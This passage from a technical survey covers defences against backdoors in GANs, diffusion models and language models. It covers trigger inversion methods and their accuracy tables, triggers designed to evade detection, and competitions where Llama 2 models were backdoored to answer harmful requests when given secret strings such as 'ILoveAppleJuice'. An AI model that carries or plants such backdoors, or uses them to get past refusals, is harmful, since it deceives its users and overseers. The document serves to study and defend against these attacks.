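A computer drawing a billion latent vectors every second since the Big Bang would have had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of hitting the region.

Random sampling is just as unlikely to find a leak confined to a ball around the trigger. In the 100-dimensional latent space used in Rawat and colleagues' experiments, two random vectors typically lie about 14 apart. If every latent vector within a distance of 1 from a randomly drawn trigger gave an abnormal image, the chance of a random sample revealing the leak would be around $10^{-101}$. The leak would have to extend to a distance of about 10 for a defender to expect one abnormal image in a million samples.

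Attackers try to keep the leak small by training the generator to switch abruptly from ordinary outputs to the target. When Rawat and colleagues generated images from inputs along a path through the trigger, the images changed very suddenly from ordinary digits to the target.

### Sampling at random

In brute-force output inspection, the defender generates a large number of images and examines the most suspicious ones. There are too many to check by hand, so a program ranks them first. If the defender has examples of a suspected target, the program can pick out the images closest to those examples. If the defender has the training data instead, the program can pick out the images farthest from any training image. With neither, it can group the generated images into clusters and pick out those farthest from every cluster's centre.

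If $n$ random images contain no abnormal ones, the defender can be 95% confident that the detection probability is below about $3/n$. A million clean images therefore rule out leaks that occur more than about three times in a million, assuming the ranking would have brought an abnormal image to someone's attention, but they provide no useful evidence about a leak with probability $2^{-128}$.

Random sampling catches crude attacks. If an attacker only adds copies of the target to the training data, the generator should produce the target about as often as it appears in that data. Rawat and colleagues had to make the target at least 10% of the training set to get a reasonable copy of it, so roughly one in ten generated images would reveal the attack.

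Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, found an even higher rate when they poisoned the training data of Stable Diffusion. They used a set of photographs in ten classes, stamped a fixed pattern on images from nine of them, and captioned the stamped images "A photo of a garbage truck". These images made up 10% of the training set. The model generated 1,000 images from that caption, and 73.4% contained the pattern. Most of those didn't show a garbage truck. If the classes were about equal in size, only around half of the training images with that caption had the pattern, so it was more common in the model's outputs than in the images it learned from.

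FID on the other captions was nearly the same for the clean model (22.91) and the poisoned one (22.88), so it did not reveal the attack. But a tester who tried the garbage truck caption, which acts as the trigger, would have noticed the problem within a few images. That caption is an ordinary phrase that a tester might well try, whereas a nonsense word would be much harder to find by chance.

### Searching with gradients

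Optimisation-based output inspection replaces random draws with a directed search. The defender chooses a suspected target $x_{\text{target}}$ and looks for the latent vector whose image comes closest to it:

$$\min_{z}\ \big\|G^*(z) - x_{\text{target}}\big\|^2$$

The defender starts from a random latent vector $z$, generates an image and computes its squared difference from the suspected target. The defender then uses the gradient to adjust $z$ so that the difference shrinks, and repeats these steps. Computing the gradients requires the model's weights, but the defender doesn't need to know the trigger.

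Rawat and colleagues compared the two methods on three small generators: a GAN and a VAE trained on MNIST (a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits) and a GAN trained on CIFAR10. The target was a cartoon devil's face, chosen because it looks nothing like the training images. They repeated each attack with the same five randomly drawn triggers.

For brute force, they generated a million images and recorded the squared distance from the target to the nearest one. For optimisation, they ran Adam, a standard gradient-based method, from five random starting points. They reported Adam's worst result over the five triggers, assuming an attacker would choose the trigger that made the target hardest to find.

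| Generator | Attack | Nearest of a million samples | Nearest found by optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST GAN | None | 1820.4 | 820.64 |
| | BAAAN | 1824.3 | 0.0814 |
| | TrAIL | 882.0 | 0.0983 |
| | ReD | 1814.1 | 0.0021 |
| | ReX | 1814.1 | 815.51 |
| MNIST VAE | None | 1756.9 | 961.12 |
| | TrAIL | 1792.2 | 0.3733 |
| | ReD | 1760.0 | 0.0274 |
| | ReX | 1756.9 | 0.0238 |
| CIFAR10 GAN | None | 1078.2 | 263.19 |
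| | BAAAN | 337.3 | 0.2179 |
| | TrAIL | 857.1 | 0.5112 |
| | ReD | 1069.1 | 0.0024 |
| | ReX | 1078.2 | 362.50 |

The contrast between random sampling and optimisation is clearest for ReD on the MNIST GAN. The nearest of a million random images is 1814.1 from the target, about the same as for the clean model. Optimisation gets within 0.0021 of the target on the backdoored model, but no closer than 820.64 on the clean one. This gap is so large that the defender's exact choice of threshold hardly matters.

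For TrAIL on both GANs and BAAAN on CIFAR10, the nearest random image is much closer to the target than it is for the clean model. A defender would have trouble using this difference. Rawat and colleagues report that none of the million images resembled the target, and a real defender has no clean copy of the model to compare against, so they could not tell that 882.0 is unusually low.

The search can find a closer copy of the target than the attacker's trigger produces. On the VAE with ReX, the trigger gives an image that differs from the target by 0.51 on average, while the search gets within 0.0238. The defender therefore only needs to find some point in the region around the trigger, not the exact trigger. Gradients can lead the search to this region, which random sampling almost never reaches.

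### Why the search fails on ReX

The search fails against ReX on the two GANs. The result for MNIST, 815.51, is almost the same as for the clean model, and on CIFAR10 the search ends farther from the target than it does on the clean model. Rawat and colleagues suspect that vanishing gradients are the cause. ReX keeps the original neurons separate from the new ones that produce the target. If the new neurons barely respond to ordinary latent vectors, the gradient contains almost no information about where the trigger is.

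Rawat and colleagues got better results by searching for latent vectors that strongly activate the new neurons. They warn that this requires a defender to know a lot about the attack, including which neurons are new. For the small GANs, however, static inspection could separate the new neurons from the original ones, because the blocks of zeros in the weights divide the neurons into two groups. The defender could then run the search on each group in turn.

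It's less clear why the ordinary search works for ReX on the VAE. Rawat and colleagues suggest that the VAE's smaller size makes the squared difference change more smoothly as the latent vector changes. But VAEs and GANs are also trained differently, and nobody varied the size alone. ReX changed the VAE's ordinary images less than the CIFAR10 GAN's, so a more noticeable backdoor doesn't explain the result.

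### The defender has to guess the target

In every success in the table, the search had a big advantage because Rawat and colleagues gave it the exact picture that the attacker had used. A real defender has at most a list of things to worry about, such as known illegal images or a competitor's logo, and has to run a separate search for each.

A nearly correct guess at the target may not be enough, because squared difference compares images pixel by pixel. Two pictures of a stop sign can have a large squared difference if one sign is larger or further to the left. The defender could instead compare features extracted by an image-recognition network, which are less sensitive to such changes. Rawat and colleagues mention this option but report no results for it.

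The attacker's target can also be a whole class of images. In another experiment, Rawat and colleagues made a digit generator produce pictures of clothing, with a different picture for each of infinitely many triggers. A defender would need to search for clothing in general, and the researchers don't report whether either kind of output inspection would find it.

If the defender has no idea what the target is, Rawat and colleagues suggest searching for images unusually far from the average training image or from random outputs. They didn't test this either, and it would probably raise many false alarms, because an unrestricted search can reach latent vectors far outside the normal range, where even a clean generator may produce nonsense. For diffusion models, *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) reconstructs the trigger instead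 of guessing the target, then checks whether the resulting images are unusually alike.

### Do backdoors hide in the output distribution?

In *Position: Generative Distributional Integrity against Backdoor Attacks*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Han, Ni and colleagues (2026) argue that current defences are not good enough for generative models because a generative backdoor hides within the model's output distribution, where it is hard to detect by looking for known patterns. They want defenders to protect the stability and accuracy of the whole distribution, and call for "parameter-level verification" and certification across different types of data.

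The GAN results support the claim that ordinary outputs reveal very little, since a million samples failed to expose any of the attacks in the table. These backdoors are hidden because only a tiny region of latent space around the trigger produces the target. The devil's face is practically absent from the output distribution, so it's misleading to describe the backdoors as hidden there. A computation bypass leaves the distribution of ordinary outputs unchanged, so a backdoored model would pass even a perfect check of that distribution.

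The bypass is a good reason to verify parameters, as Han and colleagues recommend. But static inspection misses TrAIL and ReD. The best method against those in these experiments is to search the outputs, using the weights to compute gradients. The results therefore favour combining static inspection with output searches.

The position paper's argument works better for poisoned training data. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack that changes how often two features appear together without changing how often each appears. The attack has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor, but it does hide in the distribution. Suppose half the faces in a training set smile and half wear hats, independently, so each of the four combinations makes up 25% of the images. The attacker edits the images until 35% have both features, 35% have neither, and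 15% have each feature alone. Half the faces still smile and half still wear hats, but the correlation between smiling and hats has risen from 0 to 0.4.

Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on a GAN and a diffusion model, using photographs of faces and food. The generated images showed the altered associations, while FID stayed about the same. No single image looks wrong, so searching for a strange output would not reveal the attack. A defender would have to check how often every pair of features appears together and compare that with clean data, and the attacker can choose a feature that nobody has labelled.

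Han and colleagues also warn about backdoors that spread through synthetic training data. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that open-source diffusion models can memorise triggers meant for other models and reproduce them in generated images. A model trained on those images can then acquire the backdoor. In this case the trigger appears in the diffusion model's ordinary outputs, where a defender has some chance of seeing it.

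Language models may leave subtler traces in their ordinary outputs. The blog post *can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning* describes training a second language model on outputs that a backdoored model had produced without its trigger. The second model acquired the backdoor, so the ordinary text must have contained some information about it. The post suggests that this could help detect backdoors whose trigger is unknown, but leaves developing such a detector to future work.

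### Which inspection catches which attack

Rawat and colleagues summarise their findings for GANs and VAEs as follows. "With expertise" marks cases where the defender needs substantial knowledge or skill, such as a good guess at the target.

| Attack | Static inspection | Brute-force sampling | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation bypass | Yes | No | No |
| Data poisoning | No | Yes | Yes |
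| BAAAN | No | No | With expertise |
| TrAIL | No | No | With expertise |
| ReD | No | No | With expertise |
| ReX | With expertise | No | No |

No single kind of inspection works against every attack, so Rawat and colleagues recommend using several together. They still advise extensive random sampling, despite its poor results, and a close look at any unusual images.

The ReX row in Rawat and colleagues' table is accurate only for the two small GANs. It lists optimisation as failing, but optimisation easily found the target on the VAE, and they think it is the only method that could find the backdoor in StyleGAN.

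The reported experiments don't include such a search on StyleGAN, so they don't show whether it would work there. It might not, because StyleGAN's images also change abruptly near the trigger, and the search could run into the same vanishing gradients as on the small GANs.

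## Reconstructing the trigger of a diffusion model

If a diffusion model has a trigger in its starting noise, a defender can reconstruct the trigger from the model itself, which researchers call trigger inversion. Unlike searching a GAN for a hidden target, this doesn't require the defender to guess what the target looks like.

An and colleagues built Elijah, the first defence of this kind for diffusion models. The defender reconstructs a candidate trigger, uses it to decide whether the model has a backdoor, and then retrains the model to ignore the trigger.

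### Finding the shift at the noisiest step

The attacker has to maintain the trigger's shift at every sampling step, but Elijah searches for it only at step $T$, where sampling begins and the input is pure noise.

Let $M$ be the network that predicts the noise (written $\epsilon_\theta$ in the earlier formulas). On ordinary starting noise, its predictions average out to about zero. In a backdoored model, adding the trigger moves this average by a fixed fraction of the trigger. The defender therefore looks for a pattern $\tau$ that has the same effect:

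$$\min_\tau\ \big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}[M(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)] - \lambda\tau\,\big\|$$

Here $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\lambda$ is the fraction. For CIFAR10 models, the defender starts with a pattern $\tau$ of random values between 0 and 1, adds it to 100 samples of noise, runs the network once on each, and averages the predictions. The defender then uses the gradient to change $\tau$ so that the average moves closer to $\lambda\tau$, and repeats this for 100 rounds.

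An and colleagues search for the trigger using only step $T$, the first step of sampling, because its input is random noise that anyone can generate. At any later step, the defender would first have to run the sampler to learn what the inputs look like. The search therefore needs neither real images nor the target, which appears only at the end of sampling.

They set $\lambda = 0.5$ for DDPMs after trying values from 0 to 1 on some of their models. This value is close to BadDiffusion's coefficient for the trigger, $c_t$, which is about 0.503 at step $T$ with the schedule of Ho and colleagues.

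A clean network should pass an added pattern through at nearly full strength, because its input at step $T$ is almost entirely noise and its best prediction of the noise is therefore roughly the input itself. The backdoored network passes the trigger through at half strength because the attacker trained it to treat the trigger differently.

An all-zero pattern also satisfies the formula, and Elijah's loss does not rule it out. The search usually finds a pattern that differs somewhat from the attacker's trigger but still activates the backdoor.

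### Deciding whether the model has a backdoor

The search returns some pattern for every model, including clean ones, so the defender has to test it. In Elijah, the defender adds $\tau$ to 16 samples of noise, generates 16 images, and computes two numbers. The first is the uniformity score, the average distance between pairs of images:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\,\|x_i - x_j\|$$

Despite the name, a low score means the images are alike. The second number is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is high for speckled, noisy images. A backdoored model should turn all 16 samples into the target, which gives low values for both. A clean model has never trained on shifted noise and tends to produce varied, poor-quality images.

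An and colleagues set the dividing line in two ways. If the defender has some clean models and some backdoored by a different attack, they train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. If the defender has only clean models, they choose a threshold that 5% of those models fall below.

A 5% false positive rate is high for screening downloaded models. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor and the test detects every backdoor, about five of every six models it flags will be clean.

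### Removing the backdoor

To remove the backdoor, the defender makes a copy $M_f$ of the network, freezes its weights, and trains the original $M_\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|M_\theta(\epsilon+\tau) - M_f(\epsilon)\| \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\|M_\theta(\epsilon) - M_f(\epsilon)\| \;+\; L$$

The first term trains the network to respond to triggered noise as the frozen copy responds to the same noise without the trigger. The second term keeps the network's behaviour on clean noise unchanged. $L$ is the ordinary training loss for a diffusion model. The frozen copy also contains the backdoor, but it works as a reference because it receives only clean noise. Without a fixed reference, the network could reduce the first term by changing its clean behaviour to match its backdoored behaviour.

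With only the first two terms, the attacker's trigger stopped working within 20 updates. But when An and colleagues ran the inversion again, they found another pattern that still produced the target, so they added the third term. A defender should therefore repeat the inversion after any attempt at removal, since the backdoor may remain even if the original trigger no longer works.

The third term requires images, for which An and colleagues used either 10% of the real training data or the same number of images generated by the suspect model. Both worked equally well, and the attack success rate fell to zero within five passes through the data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 10% of real images, without the first two terms, left the success rate close to 100%.

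### Elijah's results

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, using 13 samplers. The backdoors came from BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. The models were DDPMs, latent diffusion models (which work on compressed images), and noise conditional score networks (NCSNs), which are closely related to DDPMs. Some generated CIFAR10 images and others faces like those in CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 photographs.

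| Attack and model | Accuracy, random forest | Accuracy, uniformity threshold | Change in attack success | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, DDPM, CIFAR10 | 100% | 92.0% | −100% | 0% |
| BadDiffusion, DDPM, faces | 100% | 100% | −100% | +10% |
| TrojDiff, DDPM, CIFAR10 | 98.4% | 100% | −100% | +4% |
| TrojDiff, DDIM sampler, CIFAR10 | 98.4% | 100% | −100% | +3% |
| VillanDiffusion, NCSN, CIFAR10 | 100% | 100% | −96% | +17% |
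| VillanDiffusion, latent, faces | 100% | 100% | −100% | −31% |
| VillanDiffusion, 11 fast samplers, CIFAR10 | 100% | 100% | −100% | +17% |

The changes are relative to the backdoored model. An and colleagues report that retraining increased FID by 3% on average, but the 31% improvement in the latent model pulls that average down. Without that model, the average increase is about 8.5%, and FID rose by 25% with two of the fast samplers.

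The false positive rate is also less certain than it appears from the accuracies, because An and colleagues kept only a fifth of the clean models, about 30, for testing. Even if none of them set off an alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

When An and colleagues varied the attacks, Elijah detected and removed TrojDiff backdoors with square triggers from 3 to 9 pixels wide, and BadDiffusion backdoors with poison rates from 5% to 90%. They also tried two obvious ways to evade it. One added Elijah's removal loss to the attacker's training loss, and the other left step $T$ clean and started the shift one step later. Neither produced a working backdoor, but this doesn't rule out other ways to evade Elijah.

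### TERD: cancelling the unknown fraction

Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, objected that the right value of $\lambda$ depends on the attack. TrojDiff trains the network to predict the noise with no trigger term, so by their analysis the correct fraction is zero. For a new attack, the defender can't know the fraction. They also write that BadDiffusion's fraction approaches 1 at the noisiest step, but with the usual schedule their own formula gives about one half. Elijah's choice therefore suits BadDiffusion better than they suggest.

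Their solution is to make the fraction cancel out. The defender adds the candidate trigger $r$ to two different noise samples, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, and subtracts the true noise from each prediction. If $r$ is the real trigger, the same shift remains both times, whatever its size. The search therefore minimises the difference between the two remainders:

$$\big\|\,[M(x_t(\epsilon_1,r),t)-\epsilon_1] - [M(x_t(\epsilon_2,r),t)-\epsilon_2]\,\big\| - \mu\|r\|$$

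The last term rewards larger patterns so the search doesn't collapse to zero. The real trigger makes the difference small, but a small difference doesn't prove that the defender has found the trigger.

The input $x_t$ depends on the target, which the defender doesn't know. TERD handles this in two stages:

1. For 3,000 rounds, the defender uses only the noisiest 1% of steps and puts random noise in place of the target. The target has so little weight at these steps that the substitution hardly matters.
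2. For 1,000 more rounds, the defender generates an image from the current candidate with a fast ten-step sampler and treats that image as the target. This gives better inputs for the noisiest steps and also lets the defender use the cleanest ones.

Mo and colleagues measured the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the reconstructed and real triggers. Averaged over three attacks, the distance was 21.9 with the first stage alone, 23.6 with the second alone, and 18.3 with both.

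TERD also differs from Elijah in how it detects a backdoor. Elijah relies on all the images being alike, but an attacker can give one trigger several targets, as the TrojDiff researchers did. Mo and colleagues therefore examine the reconstructed trigger instead of the images. For each pixel value, they compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of triggered and ordinary noise, a measure of how far one distribution is from the other. If the trigger only shifts the noise by $r_i$ at pixel value $i$, the divergence there is $r_i^2/2$.

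A trigger that covers the whole image raises the average of these divergences, while a small patch raises their variance. For clean models, the search usually ends near zero, so both the average and the variance are low. Mo and colleagues flag a model if either is more than three standard deviations above the mean for a set of clean models. They also use the reconstructed trigger to screen individual inputs.

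On CIFAR10, the detector correctly classified all 100 clean models and all 120 backdoored ones for each attack. With the same CIFAR10 setup, it also made no errors on models that generate higher-resolution faces, so the defender may not need new reference models for each kind of image. Reconstructing a trigger took 11 to 24 minutes on one GPU, less than 1% of the time needed to train the model.

Elijah did far worse in the tests by Mo and colleagues than in those by An and colleagues. With only clean reference models, it correctly classified 68% of the clean models and caught 22% of those backdoored by BadDiffusion. With a trained detector, it flagged all the clean models in the TrojDiff test as backdoored. Mo and colleagues say that the images generated from Elijah's reconstructed triggers were sometimes very poor, which would make any test based on images unreliable. Another possible reason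 is that they trained the detector on models with a single trigger and target, while An and colleagues used a much more varied collection.

### PureDiffusion: following the shift over many steps

*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, by Truong and Le, describes a method called PureDiffusion. Its main change is to search for the shift at many sampling steps instead of only the first. Since sampling reverses the noising process, Truong and Le reason that the network should remove as much of the trigger at each step as the attacker added at that step during training. For BadDiffusion, this gives the fraction

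$$\lambda_t = \frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t} = \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

which is the coefficient $c_t$ from the attack's own training loss. They derive similar formulas for TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. Their fraction for TrojDiff is generally not zero, so they disagree with Mo and colleagues about what that attack teaches the network.

The defender then searches for a pattern $\delta$ that fits across steps:

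$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\big\|M(x_t(\delta,\epsilon),\,t) - \lambda_t\,\delta\big\|^2$$

In each round, the defender picks a random step, runs the sampler from triggered noise down to that step, and backpropagates through the whole run. This uses a lot of memory, so Truong and Le limit it to the first 50 sampling steps. They report that the reconstruction takes about 40 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

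With the usual 1,000-step schedule, BadDiffusion's $\lambda_t$ is about 0.50 at all of these 50 steps, the same value that Elijah uses. The improvement on BadDiffusion therefore probably comes from the extra steps rather than from a more accurate $\lambda_t$, because a pattern that happens to fit at step $T$ may stop fitting a few steps later.

A second search then refines the pattern with a loss much like TERD's, which requires that two noise samples produce the same shift. In Truong and Le's tests, triggers from the first search alone produced the target 92.8% of the time but lay 29.8 from the real trigger in L2 distance, while those from the second alone were closer, at 19.3, but produced the target only 72.9% of the time. Running both searches in sequence raised the success rate to 93.1% and reduced the distance to 18.3.

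Truong and Le flag a model as backdoored if its ordinary images are at least five times as varied as those it generates from the reconstructed trigger, or if the trigger has an unusually high KL divergence. Each test is weak against a different kind of backdoor. Against backdoors with three targets, the image test was 66% accurate and the trigger test 98%. Against triggers made to resemble ordinary noise, the image test was 97% accurate and the trigger test 47%. Using both tests gave an accuracy of about 98% in each case.

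PureDiffusion's formula for $\lambda_t$ depends on the attack, so the defender has to guess the attack or try each formula in turn. Truong and Le suggest that someone without the model's coefficients could plant a test backdoor in a copy of the model and measure the fractions directly. They present this as a defence for people who don't have the weights, but retraining a copy requires them.

PureDiffusion's other drawback is that it doesn't remove the backdoor. A defender could use the trigger it reconstructs in Elijah's retraining step, or prune the model, as the defence Diff-Cleanse does.

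### Comparing the three methods

The published accuracies of the three methods come from different collections of models, so they don't show which method is best. But Truong and Le ran all three on the same collection of 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. They used the default triggers from the attack papers, such as grey boxes and small stop signs, and a harder set of triggers that included large stop signs and warning signs.

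| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Default | 75.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| | Difficult | 33.4% | 41.2% | 95.1% |
| TrojDiff | Default | 57.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| | Difficult | 38.2% | 77.0% | 98.8% |
| VillanDiffusion | Default | 27.7% | 91.3% | 100% |
| | Difficult | 28.3% | 32.6% | 82.7% |

Two thirds of these models have backdoors, so a detector that flagged every model would score 67% and one that flagged none would score 33%. Elijah scored above 67% in only one row. TERD scored 41.2% on difficult BadDiffusion triggers because it passed all the clean models but caught only 12% of the backdoored ones. PureDiffusion's weakest result was on difficult VillanDiffusion triggers, where it missed about a quarter of the backdoored models.

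The reconstructed triggers explain much of the difference. For a DDPM with a large stop sign as the trigger and a hat as the target, the patterns from Elijah and TERD never produced the hat, while PureDiffusion's pattern produced it 69% of the time. For an easier pair, a house as the trigger and a cat as the target, all three patterns produced the cat more than 90% of the time. Elijah and TERD also did poorly at a poison rate of 10%, where the model has learned the trigger less strongly.

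PureDiffusion's advantage is probably real, since it is large and appears for every attack. But Truong and Le chose the difficult triggers, and both sets of poor results for Elijah come from researchers proposing a rival method.

Lin and colleagues' BackdoorDM benchmark is independent of these three methods, but it doesn't compare them as detectors of backdoored models. It includes Elijah as a way to remove backdoors and TERD as a filter for individual inputs. PureDiffusion is not among its four defences.

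### A three-step version from 2026

*A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling* (2026), published in *Applied Sciences*, presents DIFFDEFEND, which searches for the trigger at three steps together (1000, 500 and 250) rather than at one or fifty. It learns the fractions along with the trigger, so the defender doesn't need to know the attack. The detection and removal stages closely follow Elijah's, with the same two measurements and the same three-part loss.

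The paper reports detection accuracy near 100%, an attack success rate near zero after removal, and a change in FID below 0.05. It used 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, the same numbers as An and colleagues, whose near-perfect detection had left little room for improvement. The two papers' FID figures aren't comparable, because this paper reports the absolute change and An and colleagues report the proportional change.

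Elijah can detect backdoors using a threshold from clean models and remove them using images that the suspect model generates. The paper is therefore mistaken in criticising Elijah for needing known backdoored models for detection and real images for removal.

DIFFDEFEND's search gives the network pure noise plus the scaled trigger at all three steps. This is right at step 1000, but at step 250 of the usual schedule the original image still has a weight of about 72%, so the network was never trained on such inputs at that step.

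The paper also offers a proof that only a backdoored model can bring the loss to zero. The proof excludes the all-zero pattern by requiring $\tau$ to have nonzero length, but a pattern arbitrarily close to zero still meets that requirement. The proof also assumes that a clean network's average output stays near zero when someone adds a pattern to the noise. This assumption is doubtful at step 1000, since a clean network should pass most of the pattern through.

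### Triggers that are hard to see

Most of the triggers in these tests were visible patterns such as boxes and signs. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Li, Ma and Cheng, 2024) learns its trigger during training instead of using one drawn by hand, and limits how much the trigger can change each pixel value, so the result looks like ordinary noise. In the paper's main CIFAR10 tests, no value changed by more than 0.2, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The backdoored model had an FID of 11.76, slightly better than the clean model's 12.80.

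The trigger is hard for a person to see, but mathematically it is large. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR10 image changes by 0.2, the shift has a length of $0.2\sqrt{3072} \approx 11$. Ordinary noise varies by only about 1 in any single direction, so a network that has learned the trigger's direction can easily recognise it, while a defender has to find that direction.

Li and colleagues tried four defences on CIFAR10 models with a picture of a hat as the target:

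- Fine-tuning on all the clean training images for five epochs left the target error at 0.007, far below the 0.241 that Chou and colleagues measured for a clean model.
- Adversarial neuron pruning, which perturbs the weights to expose the backdoor, gave black or meaningless images instead of the target.
- Inference-time clipping barely changed the target error, which went from 0.0031 to 0.0035 at a poison rate of 5%.
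- Elijah reconstructed a noisy, incorrect trigger, and the model produced only black images when they added it to the input.

Li and colleagues conclude that Elijah is "entirely ineffective" against their attack. This is fair for trigger inversion, and the removal stage can do little with a wrong trigger. The conclusion is less clear for detection. Elijah flags a model when its images are very alike and vary little between neighbouring pixels, and a batch of black images meets both conditions. Elijah might therefore have flagged this model, though for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues tested it on a single backdoored model and report no detection rate, so their experiment can't settle this.

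When Mo and colleagues shrank the triggers of existing attacks to a tenth of their size, TERD missed some of the backdoors. They argue that this doesn't matter much, because such a weak trigger also damages the model's ordinary images and a user would notice. Li and colleagues weaken this argument because they found a faint trigger that didn't damage ordinary images.

Of the later work, PureDiffusion comes closest to an answer. Its two detection rules together were 98% accurate on triggers that resemble ordinary noise. Truong and Le made those triggers by limiting their size. They don't describe training the trigger and the model together, as Li and colleagues did, so a learned trigger could still be harder to find.

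The attack may also be harder to carry out than the original results suggest. Lin and colleagues ran it in BackdoorDM alongside three other attacks, all with a cat as the target and a poison rate of 10%.

| Attack | Target error | FID |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.020 | 18.21 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.030 | 13.50 |
| TrojDiff | 0.070 | 19.71 |
| Learned, inconspicuous trigger | 0.095 | 58.19 |

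The learned trigger came last on both measures, and an FID of 58 would put off many users even without a defence. Li and colleagues report an FID of 12.56 with a cat as the target, and only about 18 with half the training data poisoned, so the choice of target and poison rate doesn't explain the gap. Lin and colleagues' version of the attack may differ from the original, because they list a grey box as the trigger, whereas the attack is supposed to learn its trigger.

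Li and colleagues also designed a trigger that none of these searches would find. This version of their attack targets diffusion models that edit a photograph by filling in a masked area to match a caption. The trigger is a faint change to the photograph. Elijah would miss it because it searches for a shift in the starting noise, which this attack leaves unchanged. To reconstruct the trigger, a defender would have to search over changes to the photograph, and those changes can differ from one photograph to the next.

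## Reconstructing triggers in language models

Reconstructing a trigger is harder in a language model than in a diffusion model, because a defender can't adjust words by small amounts as they can pixels. Two recent methods avoid most of the search through possible word sequences. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a 2026 Microsoft paper by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, describes how to look for the trigger in training data that the model has memorised.

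### Why the search is harder for text

A language model processes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". The defender can use the gradient to find promising replacement tokens, but has to try each one to learn whether it helps.

The defender also can't try every possible target phrase. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are $32{,}000^7 \approx 3 \times 10^{31}$ possible seven-token targets. The defender usually knows neither the target nor the trigger. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and make the model produce every token of the target, since one wrong token early in the answer can change the rest.

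Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the target together. They planted a backdoor in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using "Thunder rolls across the sky" as the trigger, and ran four existing search methods for 1,000 steps each. All four ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and target give 0.1. On a larger collection of models, five such methods had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so random guessing would get 0.5.

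Some words produce the target output even in a model without a backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a search for a trigger that makes a model classify text as positive. The search may return "magnificent", which naturally makes text more positive, so the defender has to exclude such words.

The target may also be a policy, such as writing insecure code or obeying harmful requests. The model's output then varies with the prompt, so there is no fixed text to search for.

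### What the competitions found

The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, gave participants much more information than a real defender would have. The organisers planted 1,000 backdoors in one language model, with 100 target texts and 10 triggers for each. Participants received all the targets, along with the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

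The organisers scored each entry on success rate, which is how closely the model's output matched the target when it received the submitted trigger, and on recall, which is how closely the submitted triggers matched the wording of the real ones. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report a success rate of 0.987 and a recall of 0.167 for the winning team. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because some of their words match by accident. The participants had learned to force the model to produce the target while learning almost nothing about the attacker's triggers.

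The winners used a version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). At each step, GCG uses the gradient to list promising replacements for every token in the candidate trigger, tries a random selection of them, and keeps the best. This search tends to move away from the real trigger because, as Maloyan and colleagues found, small changes to the real trigger often make it work better. The organisers tried to fix this in the models for the final phase, with partial success.

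*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) summarises what one participating team learned. Maloyan and colleagues credit the team with finding that a search for one target's trigger goes much faster if it starts from a known trigger for another target, even if the two have nothing in common. This suggests that the backdoors are connected inside the model, but a defender needs at least one real trigger to speed up the search this way.

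*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a later account of the same experiments, hypothesises that the gap between success and recall grows with model size.

The low recall matters for detection because a defender who searches long enough may also be able to make a clean model produce a given text. Finding a string that produces the text is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor.

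A second competition, at the SaTML conference in 2024, used backdoors whose target was a policy. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five Llama 2 models trained to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt ended with a secret string. For each model, teams had to find a string that made its answers as harmful as possible, as scored by a separate model.

This time one entrant, Krystof Mitka, found one trigger exactly ("ILoveAppleJuice") and another except for its final exclamation mark ("GlobalWarmingIsReal!"). But for the model with the "ILoveAppleJuice" trigger, the winning team found a string that produced more harmful answers than the real trigger and shared no token with it. For another model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", no team found a string that worked nearly as well.

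The two best entries relied on having all five models. The organisers had trained them from the same base model, so the tokens in one model's trigger had unusual internal representations in that model compared with the other four. For four of the models, comparing representations reduced the winning team's search from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62. Rando and colleagues note that a real defender is unlikely to have such a set of models. The organisers had also poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong, although 5% would have been enough for the attack to work.

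### BAIT: searching for the target

BAIT exploits the fact that a model trained to write a target after a trigger also learns to predict each word of the target from the words before it. If a defender supplies the first word of the target, the model will often write the rest without the trigger.

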